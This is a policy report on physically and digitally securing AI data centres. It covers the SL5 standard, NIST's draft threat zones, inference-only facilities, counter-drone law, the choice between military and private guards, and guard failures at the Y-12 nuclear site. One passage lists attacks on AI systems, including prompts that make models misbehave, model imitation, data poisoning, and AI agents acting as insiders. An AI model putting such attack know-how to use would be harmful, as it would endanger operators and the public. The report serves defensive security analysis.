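A company that wants to move up the scale has no established official standard for AI data centres to follow, although section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to write security requirements for its own AI suppliers. There are many general computer security standards. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a paper from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the most widely used ones with the needs of a site where a single company trains its own models. It concludes that they work well for the ordinary data centres they were written for but do not cover several features of AI training.

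One gap is the traffic inside a training cluster. Defenders of an ordinary data centre concentrate on what comes in and goes out, but most of a cluster's traffic passes between its chips, too fast for the usual inspection tools. Checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that engineers save so they can resume after a breakdown, are another gap, because somebody could steal or tamper with them. If the security team suspects an intruder, it may have to stop a very expensive training run to investigate, so managers have a reason to wait.

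NIST is trying to fill some of these gaps. In their July draft, SP 800-239, Guo and Tomlinson use the four zones of the computing environment to work out where attacks could come from:

- In the access zone, attackers can send prompts that make a model misbehave, or collect enough of its answers to imitate it.
- In the computing zone, several customers may share a chip. If the operator does not clear the chip's memory between jobs, one customer may be able to read what another has left behind.
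- In the storage zone, the main dangers are theft and poisoned data.
- In the management zone, administrators can control a small processor on each server that lets them restart and update it remotely. This processor works below the operating system, so an intruder who takes it over can survive a complete reinstallation of the software.

The draft also covers threats that span the zones, including corrupt suppliers and insiders. Guo and Tomlinson count AI agents, programs that act on their own with access to a company's systems, as a kind of insider. They also describe a problem of trust between the three parties at a shared site. The customer wants to hide its data, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the operator has to worry about malicious code from either. This problem arises when a government department runs a supplier's model in a third company's building.

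Recommended measures include logging requests and answers, checking every user and device continuously, using confidential computing, and having a person approve critical actions. Some attacks will still be hard to spot, because sabotage can look like a breakdown. At the largest sites, hardware fails every day and sometimes every hour, and some faulty chips produce wrong answers without any error message.

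The draft offers little help in choosing between soldiers and private guards, because NIST has left everything outside the computing environment to the companion project. That project was at the discussion stage in July. The agenda for a NIST workshop on AI data centre security (NIST, 2026) includes a session on facilities, chaired by two officials from the Pentagon's supercomputing programme, whose subjects include physical and personnel security. It also lists a talk from Tomlinson on a "security standard framework" and one from RAND on an SL3 standard. NIST took public comments on the draft until 25 September, and its page for Guo and Tomlinson listed no later version in late August.

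### The SL5 Standard

The most detailed public account of the missing parts is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), in which Thiergart's task force sets out 43 controls in ten families. The standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that US agencies use, which means it keeps the catalogue's wording and fills in the blanks. For instance, the catalogue requires an organisation to let only certain people into a building without an escort, and the overlay specifies which people.

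This first draft covers only measures that take years to arrange. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. It intends SL5 mainly for a developer whose models can do most AI research by themselves.

The standard begins with isolation. Everything on the SL5 network is cut off from the internet. Inside that network the weights stay in "enclaves", each within a single facility, and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues have not chosen a limit. As an illustration, take one megabit per second and a model of 2 terabytes:

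16 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 16 million seconds, or about 185 days

A thief would need the connection's full capacity for six months, leaving none for anyone else. That capacity is about 20,000 words of plain text a second, which is plenty for a research team, but a public chatbot sending ten words a second to each of 10,000 users would need five times as much. This may help explain why RAND's specialists disagreed about such limits, with some calling them extremely useful and others saying they would not work and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

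Equipment on the SL5 network must be in a "Red Zone", built to the rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Computers give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing, so the builders line the zone with shielding. The racks that process the weights need a second layer that cuts signal power by 100 decibels, or a factor of 10 billion. A company could not quickly add all this to a finished data centre.

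Alarms in a Red Zone need a response within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or 15 minutes if it is in approved locked containers. Operators cannot lock a hall of running computers in containers, so the five-minute limit probably applies. Police driving from the nearest town will often take longer, and the site would then need its own responders. The 43 controls do not specify how many guards there should be or whether they should be armed.

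The rules on who may go in are much stricter. Every entrance has two interlocking doors with sensors that stop a second person from following the first. Thiergart and colleagues divide jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Only people cleared for the highest level may enter without an escort, and two of them must be present at all times. Everyone else, including visiting repair engineers and staff cleared for the second-highest level, stays with a top-level escort who logs what they do. A guard answering an alarm would apparently also need either the top clearance or an escort able to keep up. An operator could not hire guards with that clearance at a month's notice.

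To get that clearance, an employee fills in a long form modelled on the one for US government clearances. The company interviews the employee and people who know them, and repeats the screening every 13 months. The employee also accepts restrictions on later jobs. But a company can use only records that private employers may lawfully see, and privacy laws in states such as California and Illinois may limit how closely it can monitor staff. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that private vetting can ever be good enough against a state. They suggest that the government may have to help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers.

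The chips have to be planned furthest in advance. Each accelerator must protect the model weights even when an intruder controls the server it is plugged into. To do this, it must hold its own keys, block the server from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators and run only approved code. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for part of this, and commercial makers generally do not promise protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chip. A customer that wants stronger protection has to persuade the chipmaker to add it before the design is finished, years before delivery. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that there are few suppliers, which reduces the buyer's bargaining power.

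Enforcement is also a weak point in the draft standard. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager decides whether the construction is good enough, whereas an official decides this for government rooms that hold secret information. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether the company's approval provides meaningful assurance. None of the standard's controls deals with attack from the air.

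### A data centre that only runs finished models

An operator can avoid some of these difficulties by not training models at the site. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes an SL5 facility that does only inference, running models that somebody else has already trained.

RAND divides the system into partitions connected by data diodes. A data diode has a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so data can travel only one way. A user's question can enter through one, but a hacker who hides an attack in the question cannot use that link to pull the weights out. Answers still have to leave the system, so the designers must make sure nothing else goes out with them.

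RAND wants the most important components to be formally verified, which means proving mathematically that a design does what its specification requires. A proof covers every case within the specification, including those that testers might not think to try. Proofs become very difficult for large, complicated systems, so designers leave out every unnecessary feature. A proof also does not protect against threats missing from the specification, such as two guards who have both taken a bribe.

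Users of such a data centre would have to accept limited connections, software that does not change and very little physical access. RAND recommends this kind of data centre for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and does not think it would suit most customers. An agency that wants a model to search classified files might accept these limits, but the data centre would be no use to a company that changes its product every week.

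RAND now believes that operators can build these facilities with proven technology, whereas two years earlier it had thought SL5 impossible. The new claim is narrower, because the design leaves out training and most of the conveniences of a commercial cloud. It is also untested in a real building, since RAND's next steps are detailed design and prototypes. Nor does the design protect the model before it reaches the facility. If a spy copies the weights while the developer is training them, the agency will be guarding something its adversary already has.

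### Cost, and the effect on research

Little public information exists about what SL5 would cost. Nevo thinks full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions" of dollars, but this estimate does not separate the cost of security from that of the chips and buildings. Large AI campuses with ordinary security can already cost tens of billions, so the estimate gives little idea of how much extra an operator would pay. Nevo proposes that the US government own the facilities and run them in partnership with companies, much as it does its national laboratories, starting with small pilot sites that only run finished models.

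The delays may worry AI companies more. Researchers are used to typing a command and seeing the result at once, but in a weight enclave every program would first have to pass testing and receive a digital signature. Training one model across several sites would also become harder. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft connects distant data centres by dedicated fibre for this purpose. SL5 enclaves are not allowed to connect to each other directly, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative alternative, that staff carry encrypted drives between sites once a day. If only one company accepted such rules, it would probably fall behind its rivals. Nevo argues that competition therefore discourages companies from spending enough on security, especially as the public would bear much of the harm from a theft.

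The task force has tried to limit the burden of these measures. Outside the enclaves, researchers could run experimental code in confined environments without a full human review. Nevo and the task force also want companies to prepare for SL5 now but apply the strictest rules only when a model is dangerous or valuable enough. This makes sense for chips and buildings, which take years to produce, but somebody has to pay for a shielded hall that may never need its shielding. Six months is also a long time to wait for the strictest rules to take effect, given how much the best models' hacking ability grew between April and December, and a company cannot recover weights that leak in the meantime.

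The objection is strongest against putting all of a company's research under SL5. It is a poor reason to delay SL3, which is much less inconvenient and protects against the criminals and insiders that every large developer already faces. The objection is also weaker for a government that only wants to run a finished model on secret files.

### Who could supply each layer

None of these documents divides the whole job between soldiers, employees and contractors. The nature of the work suggests that most layers of protection could come from any of several kinds of protector. But each layer also depends on decisions that the designers of the site or its equipment make long before guards arrive.

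| Layer | Public force | In-house staff | Contractor | What only the designer can supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence against air attack | Yes, if the state assigns the equipment | No, apart from warning and evacuation | Detection equipment at most | Sites far apart, with copies of data in each |
| Perimeter and armed response | Yes, if stationed close enough | Yes, within the law on private weapons | Yes, within the same law | Distance between fence and building, and a guard post within five minutes of every alarm |
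| Doors, searches and escorts | Possible, but a poor use of soldiers | Yes | Yes, with the same vetting as staff | Few entrances, interlocking doors and no windows |
| Vetting and watching insiders | Government investigators can check records closed to companies | Yes, for interviews and daily monitoring | Background checks | Systems that need two people to approve a sensitive action |
| Network defence | Intelligence about state hackers, and realistic test attacks | Yes | Yes | Isolated networks and hardware limits on outgoing data |
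| Power and cooling | Protection of substations and pipelines off site | Yes | Yes, under supervision | Separate control networks and spare capacity |
| Chips and their built-in software | Government laboratories can help test them | Checks on delivery | Specialist testing | Memory isolation, built-in keys and tamper protection |
| Shielding against leaked signals | Technical standards and inspections | Routine checks | Installation and measurement | Space and structure for the shielding |

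## What can armed forces and other public forces do that private guards cannot?

Soldiers and private guards do much the same job at the gate of a data centre. They check badges, search bags and turn people away. They differ in their legal powers and in the equipment and intelligence that support them. These differences matter a great deal in defending against a hostile state, though they add very little protection against a dishonest engineer.

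### Powers that belong to the state

Air defence is the clearest example, because companies cannot lawfully operate the missiles and fighter aircraft that stop an air raid. Even governments cannot guarantee that they will stop every drone. The UAE has some of the best-equipped air defences in the Middle East, yet Iranian drones reached two Amazon sites there in March.

The state can also use more force. In most American states, a private guard may shoot in self-defence or to save someone else, but not merely to protect property. Pentagon rules allow military guards to use deadly force, as a last resort, to protect assets that officials have designated vital to national security. Police officers can make arrests, search homes under a warrant and chase a suspect beyond the fence, while a private guard can usually only hold an intruder until the police arrive. A company cannot grant itself these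 powers, but a government can grant it some of them. Congress, for example, lets the contractors who protect nuclear weapons sites make arrests.

Intelligence agencies may intercept foreign communications and recruit informants inside hostile governments, and only a government can grant a security clearance. But companies discover some threats themselves. In May 2023, Microsoft published details of Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that broke into American utilities, nine months before CISA reported how long the hackers had been inside.

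A state can retaliate too, with sanctions, criminal charges, cyberattacks or bombs. A company that breaks into its attacker's computers commits a crime under US law.

CSIS argues that technology companies need government help because, although they have strong security teams, they have no armies or air defences, and their analysts cannot match an American intelligence community that costs $80 billion. It wants the US government to announce that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, without specifying which companies, and to answer the first such attack with decisive force. It also wants intelligence agencies to share more with companies, whose staff with security clearances complain that the intelligence they receive is thin, inconsistent or late. Finally, it suggests that the government find out whether insurers would cover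 war damage and, if not, consider acting as a backup insurer.

The threat of retaliation would have added little in March, because the United States was already bombing Iran. It might achieve more in peacetime, but the country cannot retaliate against a saboteur it cannot identify, and the threat could draw it into a war over a commercial building. Better intelligence is cheaper and less risky. Insurance would help companies rebuild, since ordinary policies usually exclude acts of war, but it cannot restore data if the only copy has burned. None of the three proposals would station soldiers at a data centre.

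### Who may disable a drone over an American data centre

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one can be a federal crime. Jamming its signals or taking over its controls may also break laws on communications and computer hacking, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) explains. Congress has exempted certain public bodies from these laws. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, extended the exemption to state and local police and widened it for the armed forces.

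| Who | Where they may disable drones | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces, and trained contractors working for the Pentagon | Sites that the Defense Secretary designates because of their military role | A threat to the site's safety or security |
| Departments of Justice and Homeland Security | Designated sites, and elsewhere to enforce the law or protect the public | A credible threat, when protecting a designated site |
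| State and local police | Places including critical infrastructure, large gatherings and prisons | FBI training, approved equipment and a credible threat |
| Data centre operators and their guards | Nowhere | They may detect drones with cameras, radar, microphones and some radio receivers |

The military's power to counter drones comes from a section of the U.S. Code titled *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*, which expires at the end of 2030. The Defense Secretary must choose each site through a risk assessment, and the site must relate directly to one of 11 kinds of military mission, such as nuclear deterrence, missile defence or special operations. One of the 11 covers any other closed property that the Pentagon owns, leases or operates, if the Secretary certifies it as critical to national defence. A private data centre on leased base land or a commercial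 site that does enough work for one of the listed missions could perhaps qualify, but an ordinary cloud campus could not.

The police power looks better suited to data centres, because it covers critical infrastructure and a police agency can approve a standing plan for one site for up to a year. Few officers can use it yet, because they must first take a two-week course at the FBI's school in Alabama, which had trained only 61 officers from 46 agencies by 1 July. According to *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026), a legal briefing from ASIS International, an association of security managers, the FBI expects to train about 150 people a year, and a police programme for disabling drones often costs around $500,000. At 150 a year, training one officer in each of the roughly 18,000 US police agencies would take 120 years. Trained agencies may help their neighbours, but a drone flying at 60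 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes, so the team would need to be at the site already.

An operator cannot pay a security firm to counter drones on behalf of the police. The federal rule of July 2026 allows contractors to maintain counter-drone equipment and help with training, but forbids them to operate it or to decide that a drone is a threat. Pentagon contractors at designated military sites face no such ban.

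All the approved police technologies that ASIS International lists detect, imitate or jam the radio signals between a drone and its pilot. Roborounds, which develops anti-drone projectiles, pointed out in a comment on the rule that jamming had led armies in Ukraine to steer drones through fibre-optic cable. Roborounds has a product to sell, but it is right that a jammer cannot cut off a pilot who is not using radio.

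Even detecting drones raises some legal concerns for operators. An FBI official said in July that operators could keep using radio receivers that do not intercept the content of signals. Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, replied for the US Chamber of Commerce that the rule itself is ambiguous and could discourage companies from using receivers that find a drone's position and course. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as they also noted, has proposed letting operators apply for flight restrictions over their sites if they can receive the identification signals that drones broadcast, but someone planning an attack is unlikely to switch that signal on.

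The U.S. Senate's *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026), a bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in April, would let private owners and their contractors disable drones after federal training. It would also protect them from most lawsuits and provide $250 million in grants. It names nuclear power stations and important parts of the electricity grid but not data centres, although the Homeland Security Secretary could add them.

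The main argument against such a bill is air safety. Jamming can disrupt the radar, communications and satellite navigation of passing airliners (Vincent, 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). Five departments signed an agreement in November under which the FAA will review new counter-drone systems for this risk, but they have not published its text. The danger is real for data centres because the world's largest cluster of them, in northern Virginia, is beside Dulles International Airport.

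Operators can take some measures against drones without anyone's permission. A military task force's guide to low-cost physical protection recommends hardening a site, obscuring it and extending its perimeter, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF 401 Offers Low-Cost Framework to Harden Sites Against Small UAS*. Netting or a screen over outdoor cooling equipment would stop some small drones but do little against the larger ones that hit Amazon. If a foreign state attacked the United States with drones like these, the armed forces could shoot them down under the president's power to defend the country, but the mainland has few permanent ground-based air defences outside the Washington area.

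### Drawbacks of using soldiers as guards

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the federal armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorises it. Troops may protect military property, and the act does not cover the National Guard when it serves under a state governor. But searching a private company's visitors or arresting trespassers on its land is ordinary police work, which falls under the ban. In September 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that the government had broken the act by using troops in Los Angeles, and barred the troops there from carrying out arrests, searches, traffic control and security patrols. An appeals court soon put the order on hold, so the limits remain in dispute. A new law from Congress would give a president clearer legal authority to post soldiers at commercial data centres.

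Guarding also takes many soldiers. Keeping one person at a post for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four soldiers working 40 hours each, or about five with leave and training. A site with 20 posts would need about 100 soldiers, and 50 such sites would need 5,000, the strength of a large army brigade. Air defence is even scarcer. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million, perhaps a hundred times as much as the drone it destroys, and a battery assigned to a data centre is unavailable to protect a city or an air base.

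Soldiers would not necessarily be good at guarding computing facilities. A guard who has never worked in a server hall may not be able to tell a routine repair from a theft, and military postings often last only two or three years. The armed forces employ excellent cyber specialists but need them for their own networks.

Free military guards would also be a public subsidy to some of the world's richest companies. An operator that expected soldiers to defend it would have less reason to pay for strong walls, its own responders or copies of data elsewhere. Some public money could be justified because the public would suffer if a foreign state stole a dangerous model or shut down a service that hospitals rely on. The case is weak for sites whose loss would mainly hurt the operator's shareholders, and the government could bill the operator even where the public would suffer.

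### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

Putting military work or soldiers in a data centre can also affect whether an enemy may lawfully attack it. The law of war allows attacks only on combatants, on civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and on military objectives. Under the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or disabling it would offer a definite military advantage at the time.

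For a data centre, the answer usually depends on how it is used. A hall whose computers choose targets or carry orders to troops clearly meets the first condition. One that stores soldiers' pay records, as the bank's data centre in Tehran did, is a harder case. The second condition may fail if the army can move its work elsewhere in minutes, because destroying the building would then gain the enemy very little. Spare capacity elsewhere may therefore give a site some legal protection as well as practical protection.

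Commercial data centres often handle both military and civilian work. Many lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective if the attacker cannot hit the military part separately. The attacker must still take precautions and call off the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Lawyers disagree about whether lost data or a week without banking counts as such harm.

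The United States has not ratified the protocol. It uses a similar definition but reads it more broadly, to include economic assets that sustain an enemy's war effort. Many other countries reject that reading, but an enemy could use it to justify attacking American data centres that earn money for the country or train its most valuable models.

The law requires an attacker to judge each building separately, regardless of the company's nationality. Iran named 18 large technology companies as legitimate targets, according to an article from the Modern War Institute at West Point, and an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month after the strikes on Amazon. CSIS doubts that Iran or Russia would care about the legal distinctions, and their conduct so far supports that doubt. Even so, a government that puts military work in a commercial data hall makes a strike on the hall easier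 to justify, and the hall's other customers may not know the military work is there.

Military guards do not by themselves make a civilian data centre a military objective. In wartime, however, the soldiers, their vehicles and any air-defence battery are lawful targets, and their presence puts those targets near the building. An enemy may also take it as evidence of secret military work inside. The protocol lets a state install defensive weapons at dams and nuclear power stations, and it forbids the enemy to attack those weapons as long as the defenders use them only to repel attacks on the site. It has no such rule for data centres.

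Private guards are civilians, even if they carry pistols to deter thieves. If they fight enemy forces to defend a data centre that is a military objective, they probably lose their protection from attack while they are fighting. An operator could not reasonably ask guards hired to check badges to take that risk.

### Data centres on military bases

The armed forces are now offering companies land for data centres, but the terms suggest that the land does not come with military protection at no extra cost.

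Defense One's *The Air Force wants to put private AI data centers* reports that the Air Force offered more than 3,000 acres at five bases in October 2025, over two thirds of it at Edwards, an aircraft test base in California. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* says that private companies will own, finance, build and run the sites, and that the data centres "will primarily support commercial use". The Air Force does not promise to buy any computing from them, and any unit that wanted some would have to negotiate a separate contract.

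The Air Force was asked whether builders and data centre staff would have to go through base security every day. It replied that it would make every effort to "move the fence" so that people could reach the site without entering the base. They must meet the base's security requirements only where this is not feasible. The preferred arrangement therefore leaves the data centre outside the protection that a company might have hoped to get by building on military land.

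This makes sense for the Air Force, which mainly worries about protecting the base from its new neighbours. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Defense One that letting many people onto bases would create openings for espionage and sabotage. A spokesperson answered that the Air Force would take precautions to protect "the installation and its assets".

The data centre would keep some military protection even if the fence were moved to leave it outside. Since December 2025, base commanders have been able to act against drones beyond the fence line, according to *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a fact sheet from the Department of War (the Pentagon's current name). The policy also counts unauthorised surveillance as a threat, so a commander could stop a drone over the leased land if it was spying on the base. Protecting the data centre itself would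 require a designation from the Defense Secretary.

The Air Force also wants first refusal on the output of any power plant a developer builds for its data centre, so that the base can keep running if the grid fails. However, an enemy could then argue that the plant supports military operations. A data centre next to a runway may also be damaged by bombs that miss the runway.

*Army plans to host new commercial data centers* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that the Army plans to exchange land for access to computing power. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll has called AI "a strategic asset for the Army". In March 2026 the Army chose the investment firm Carlyle to negotiate for 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data centre company CyrusOne for about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. It expects the first site to start work in fiscal year 2027 and the second in 2029. Contracting documents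 also show plans for Fort Bragg and Fort Hood.

The U.S. Army's announcement, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), makes the companies responsible for financing, building, operating, maintaining and eventually dismantling the data centres, but does not cover guarding. The companies were still negotiating their leases then, so the final terms may settle who patrols the land, who answers alarms and who pays. If the Army relies on the computers, it has a stronger reason than the Air Force to help with security, but that reliance would also make the sites more likely to count as military objectives.

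The same question arises on Energy Department land. The department has chosen Amentum, a government contractor, to negotiate a lease for a data centre at the Savannah River Site, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026). Security reviews were among the steps remaining in August.

Putting a facility inside a military base might protect it less than expected. On 20 June 2025, activists from the protest group Palestine Action got into RAF Brize Norton, Britain's largest air force base. The group said that two of them rode electric scooters up to two military refuelling aircraft, sprayed red paint into the engines and left without being caught. The intruders needed no inside help or advanced equipment. Prosecutors later put the damage at about £7 million, and the government ordered a security review across its bases.

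The break-in is a reason not to assume that a site is secure because the armed forces own it. So is Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases earlier that month, when drones launched from trucks inside Russia hit bombers thousands of kilometres from the front. Vincent also reports a recent surge in unauthorised drone flights over American bases. But one break-in cannot show that military guards are worse than private ones. An airfield has a very long fence and aircraft standing in the open, while a data centre can keep its machines behind locked doors in a few buildings. The length of the fence, the speed of the response and the number of locked doors probably matter more than whether the guards are military or private.

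### State help without soldiers at the gate

Governments can give some of the help that only they can provide while leaving the operator in charge of its site. President Trump ordered a version of this in June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Section 4(c) gave the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs and the director of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI.

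The memorandum suggests that agencies could share threat intelligence, carry out mock attacks on AI systems with the companies, help vet staff, do joint security research and improve the physical and cyber security of data centres. Help with vetting may be the most valuable, given the doubts in the draft SL5 standard about private screening.

But the list covers only what the partnerships "may include", participation is voluntary for companies, and the work depends on funding from Congress. The memorandum also has no details on what help with physical security would involve. It could mean advice from an inspector, a loan of equipment or something closer to a guard force. The last would be subject to the limits on using soldiers.

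Section 4(b) gave officials 90 days to plan how to provide national security agencies with enough computing power, including new AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements". It does not specify whether the government or a company would own them. Sella Nevo's proposal for government-owned SL5 sites would fit this wording, but so would a well-guarded building that an agency rents.

The memorandum has produced few public results so far. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reported that Trump signed it in early June, which put the two deadlines in early September and early October. The Wilson Center's audit of federal AI policy covers events only up to 27 August, before either deadline. The audit counts the memorandum among the strongest public evidence of action on national security, but its wider review of AI infrastructure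 found announcements and chosen sites rather than finished data centres. The White House did not require agencies to publish the plan or name their partners, and there are good reasons to keep some details secret, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the help has arrived.

### A specialised police force

Britain has a different compromise in the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, an armed police force that Parliament created through the Energy Act 2004 to protect civil nuclear sites and nuclear material on the move. Its officers have full powers of arrest at the sites and within five kilometres of them, and they train for attacks on nuclear sites. The companies that run the sites pay for the service, although some of them are publicly owned.

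This avoids several of the problems with using soldiers. Arresting intruders is the officers' normal job, so the army does not have to enforce civilian law. Officers can learn a site's layout and dangers over many years, and a dedicated force does not pull troops away from a war. Charging the operator also reduces the subsidy. In 2023 Parliament allowed the constabulary to work outside the nuclear industry with a minister's consent, so Britain could extend the model to its most important data centres without creating a new force.

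The United States would find the constabulary harder to copy, because the constabulary protects only a small number of sites, while America has thousands of data centres. Congress would have to decide which ones deserve armed federal police, and the threshold would have to be high. Such a force might suit a few sites that hold the most dangerous models or a large amount of classified work, particularly those more than five minutes from the nearest police station.

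Even there, armed police would provide only part of the security needed. Sellafield, the largest nuclear site in Britain, has officers from the constabulary at its gates. In October 2024 a court fined the company that runs the site £332,500 after it pleaded guilty to cybersecurity failings over four years. The regulator found no evidence that anyone had exploited the weaknesses, but the officers at the gates could not have stopped a cyberattack.

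## How well have contract guards protected other high-risk sites?

No public study compares soldiers, company employees and contract guards at AI data centres. The closest evidence comes from nuclear sites, federal buildings, airports and military bases, where the US government has inspected or tested guards for decades. Most of these studies looked at only one kind of guard. Finding that contract guards miss half the knives, for example, does not show that government guards would catch more, so the cause of each failure matters as much as the failure rate.

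### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee makes uranium parts for American nuclear weapons, and it planned to spend about $150 million on security in 2012. Before dawn on 28 July that year, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that stores the site's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the outside and hit the wall with a hammer.

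The main public account is *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), which the Energy Department's Office of Inspector General published a month later. Alarms went off, but the guards handled them badly. An officer inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for that purpose, and did not notice the intruders it showed. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance workers, who often turned up at night without warning. The first officer to drive over stayed in the vehicle to answer a phone call, and said he saw the activists only when they walked up to surrender. He did not draw a weapon, and let them wander about and take things out of their bags.

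The equipment had failed too. A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders entered had been out of order for about six months. Unlike a similar plant in Texas, Y-12 did not rank its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. When staff tested a device, they checked only that it was sending a signal. Another detection feature was also broken, and nobody knew for how long. One guard thought that if it had been working, it would have revealed the intruders before they cut the innermost fence.

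One company ran the site and maintained the cameras and alarms, while another, WSI, supplied the guards under a separate contract with the government. Federal officials relied heavily on the contractors' assessments of themselves, which were favorable. Some officials also believed they could no longer order a repair if the contractor had a substitute in place, such as sending a guard to look whenever an alarm sounded near a broken camera. Everyone received a daily list of faulty equipment, but nobody assessed how the faults together affected security.

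Budget pressure may have played a part. In December 2011 the government told Y-12 to plan for a smaller security budget. WSI ended its nightly interior patrols and later announced it would cut 70 jobs.

Government guards could have made the same mistakes with the alarms. The stronger argument against contracting is that it left federal officials unsure whether they were allowed to intervene. The government first responded by putting the guards under the company that ran the site, which kept them private but ended the split between guarding the site and running it. This did not quickly solve the equipment problems. *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, by the campaign group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), quoted a later audit that found Y-12 had spent more than $50 million on its physical security system without integrating its security and access controls as required.

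### Guards who knew what was coming

An earlier scandal at Y-12 is a reason to be careful with guards' test scores. On 26 June 2003 the site staged four mock attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of them. When they won all four, the government's site manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation.

According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two members of the guard force had watched simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. They denied that this influenced their actions. The inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

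The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors, several of whom described cheating that went back to the mid-1980s. They said managers had told guards which building and even which wall the attackers would choose. By their account, guards had also put trucks in useful places beforehand and kept extra armed colleagues on standby, and some had disabled the sensors that registered simulated gunshots by putting the batteries in backwards or smearing mud or Vaseline over the sensors. The DOE Office of Inspector General found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and two employees whom witnesses had accused denied the allegations.

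Wackenhut Services, later known as WSI, was the guard contractor in 2003 and helped plan the tests that its own guards took. But several contractors had held the job since the 1980s, so if the witnesses were right, the problem was not limited to one firm. It also continued on a smaller scale. The DOE Office of Inspector General reported that about a month after the 2012 break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's written test in a guard official's patrol vehicle.

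In 2005 the DOE Office of Inspector General found that some guards at Oak Ridge, the wider complex that includes Y-12, had signed attendance sheets for training they had not received. Some were also working more than the 60 hours a week that the department considered safe.

### Whether to make nuclear guards federal employees

The Energy Department has considered employing these guards directly several times since the early 1990s, often after a strike or the threat of one. Congress told its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to study the question at six sites, where contractors employed 2,339 unionised guards. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2010) compared federal and contract guards on staffing, consistency between sites, government oversight, strikes and cost. Neither option seemed "overwhelmingly superior" to the auditors, who thought either could provide effective security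 if managed well.

Several managers thought contractors could hire guards and remove poor performers faster than the government could. Federal guards would be easier to move between sites and could not legally strike. Contract guards at the Pantex weapons plant in Texas went on strike for 44 days in 2007. The government replied that it could bring in replacements during strikes.

GAO could not estimate the costs reliably because they depended on choices nobody had made, such as whether to hire more guards or pay existing ones more overtime. Overtime could account for up to about half of a guard's pay. Federal guards would not necessarily have earned more than contract guards, because contractors' top pay rates were generally higher than the federal rates for similar work.

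The government already employed 363 agents to guard weapons material as it moved between sites. New agents had 21 weeks of basic training, compared with nine to 16 for contract guards, and agents spent about a third of their working time in training. This doesn't necessarily show that federal employment produces better site guards, because the agents drove convoys on public roads and so needed different skills, and nobody tested the two groups against each other. The department could also have required longer training in its contracts.

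In 2009, three years before the break-in at Y-12, the Department of Energy decided to keep its contract guards. It later told a Senate subcommittee that analyses had confirmed it could deal with many of the concerns without changing who employed the guards.

GAO reported that guards had performed effectively in most inspections, but such ratings are weak evidence. Y-12 had a reputation as one of the best sites in the complex, and a May 2012 assessment of its alarms indicated a high probability of detecting intruders.

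### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

Private companies own most American nuclear power plants and must defend them against the kinds of attackers described in an official "design basis threat". Some companies employ their own guards and others use contractors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, tests both kinds of guards with mock armed attacks, called force-on-force exercises.

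Each plant has an inspection every three years, normally with two exercises. NRC inspectors first study the site, use a model of it to talk through possible attacks, and look for weaknesses in the defence. Serving members of US Special Operations Command help them plan the attacks. A mock assault team, using electronic gear in place of live weapons, then tries to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

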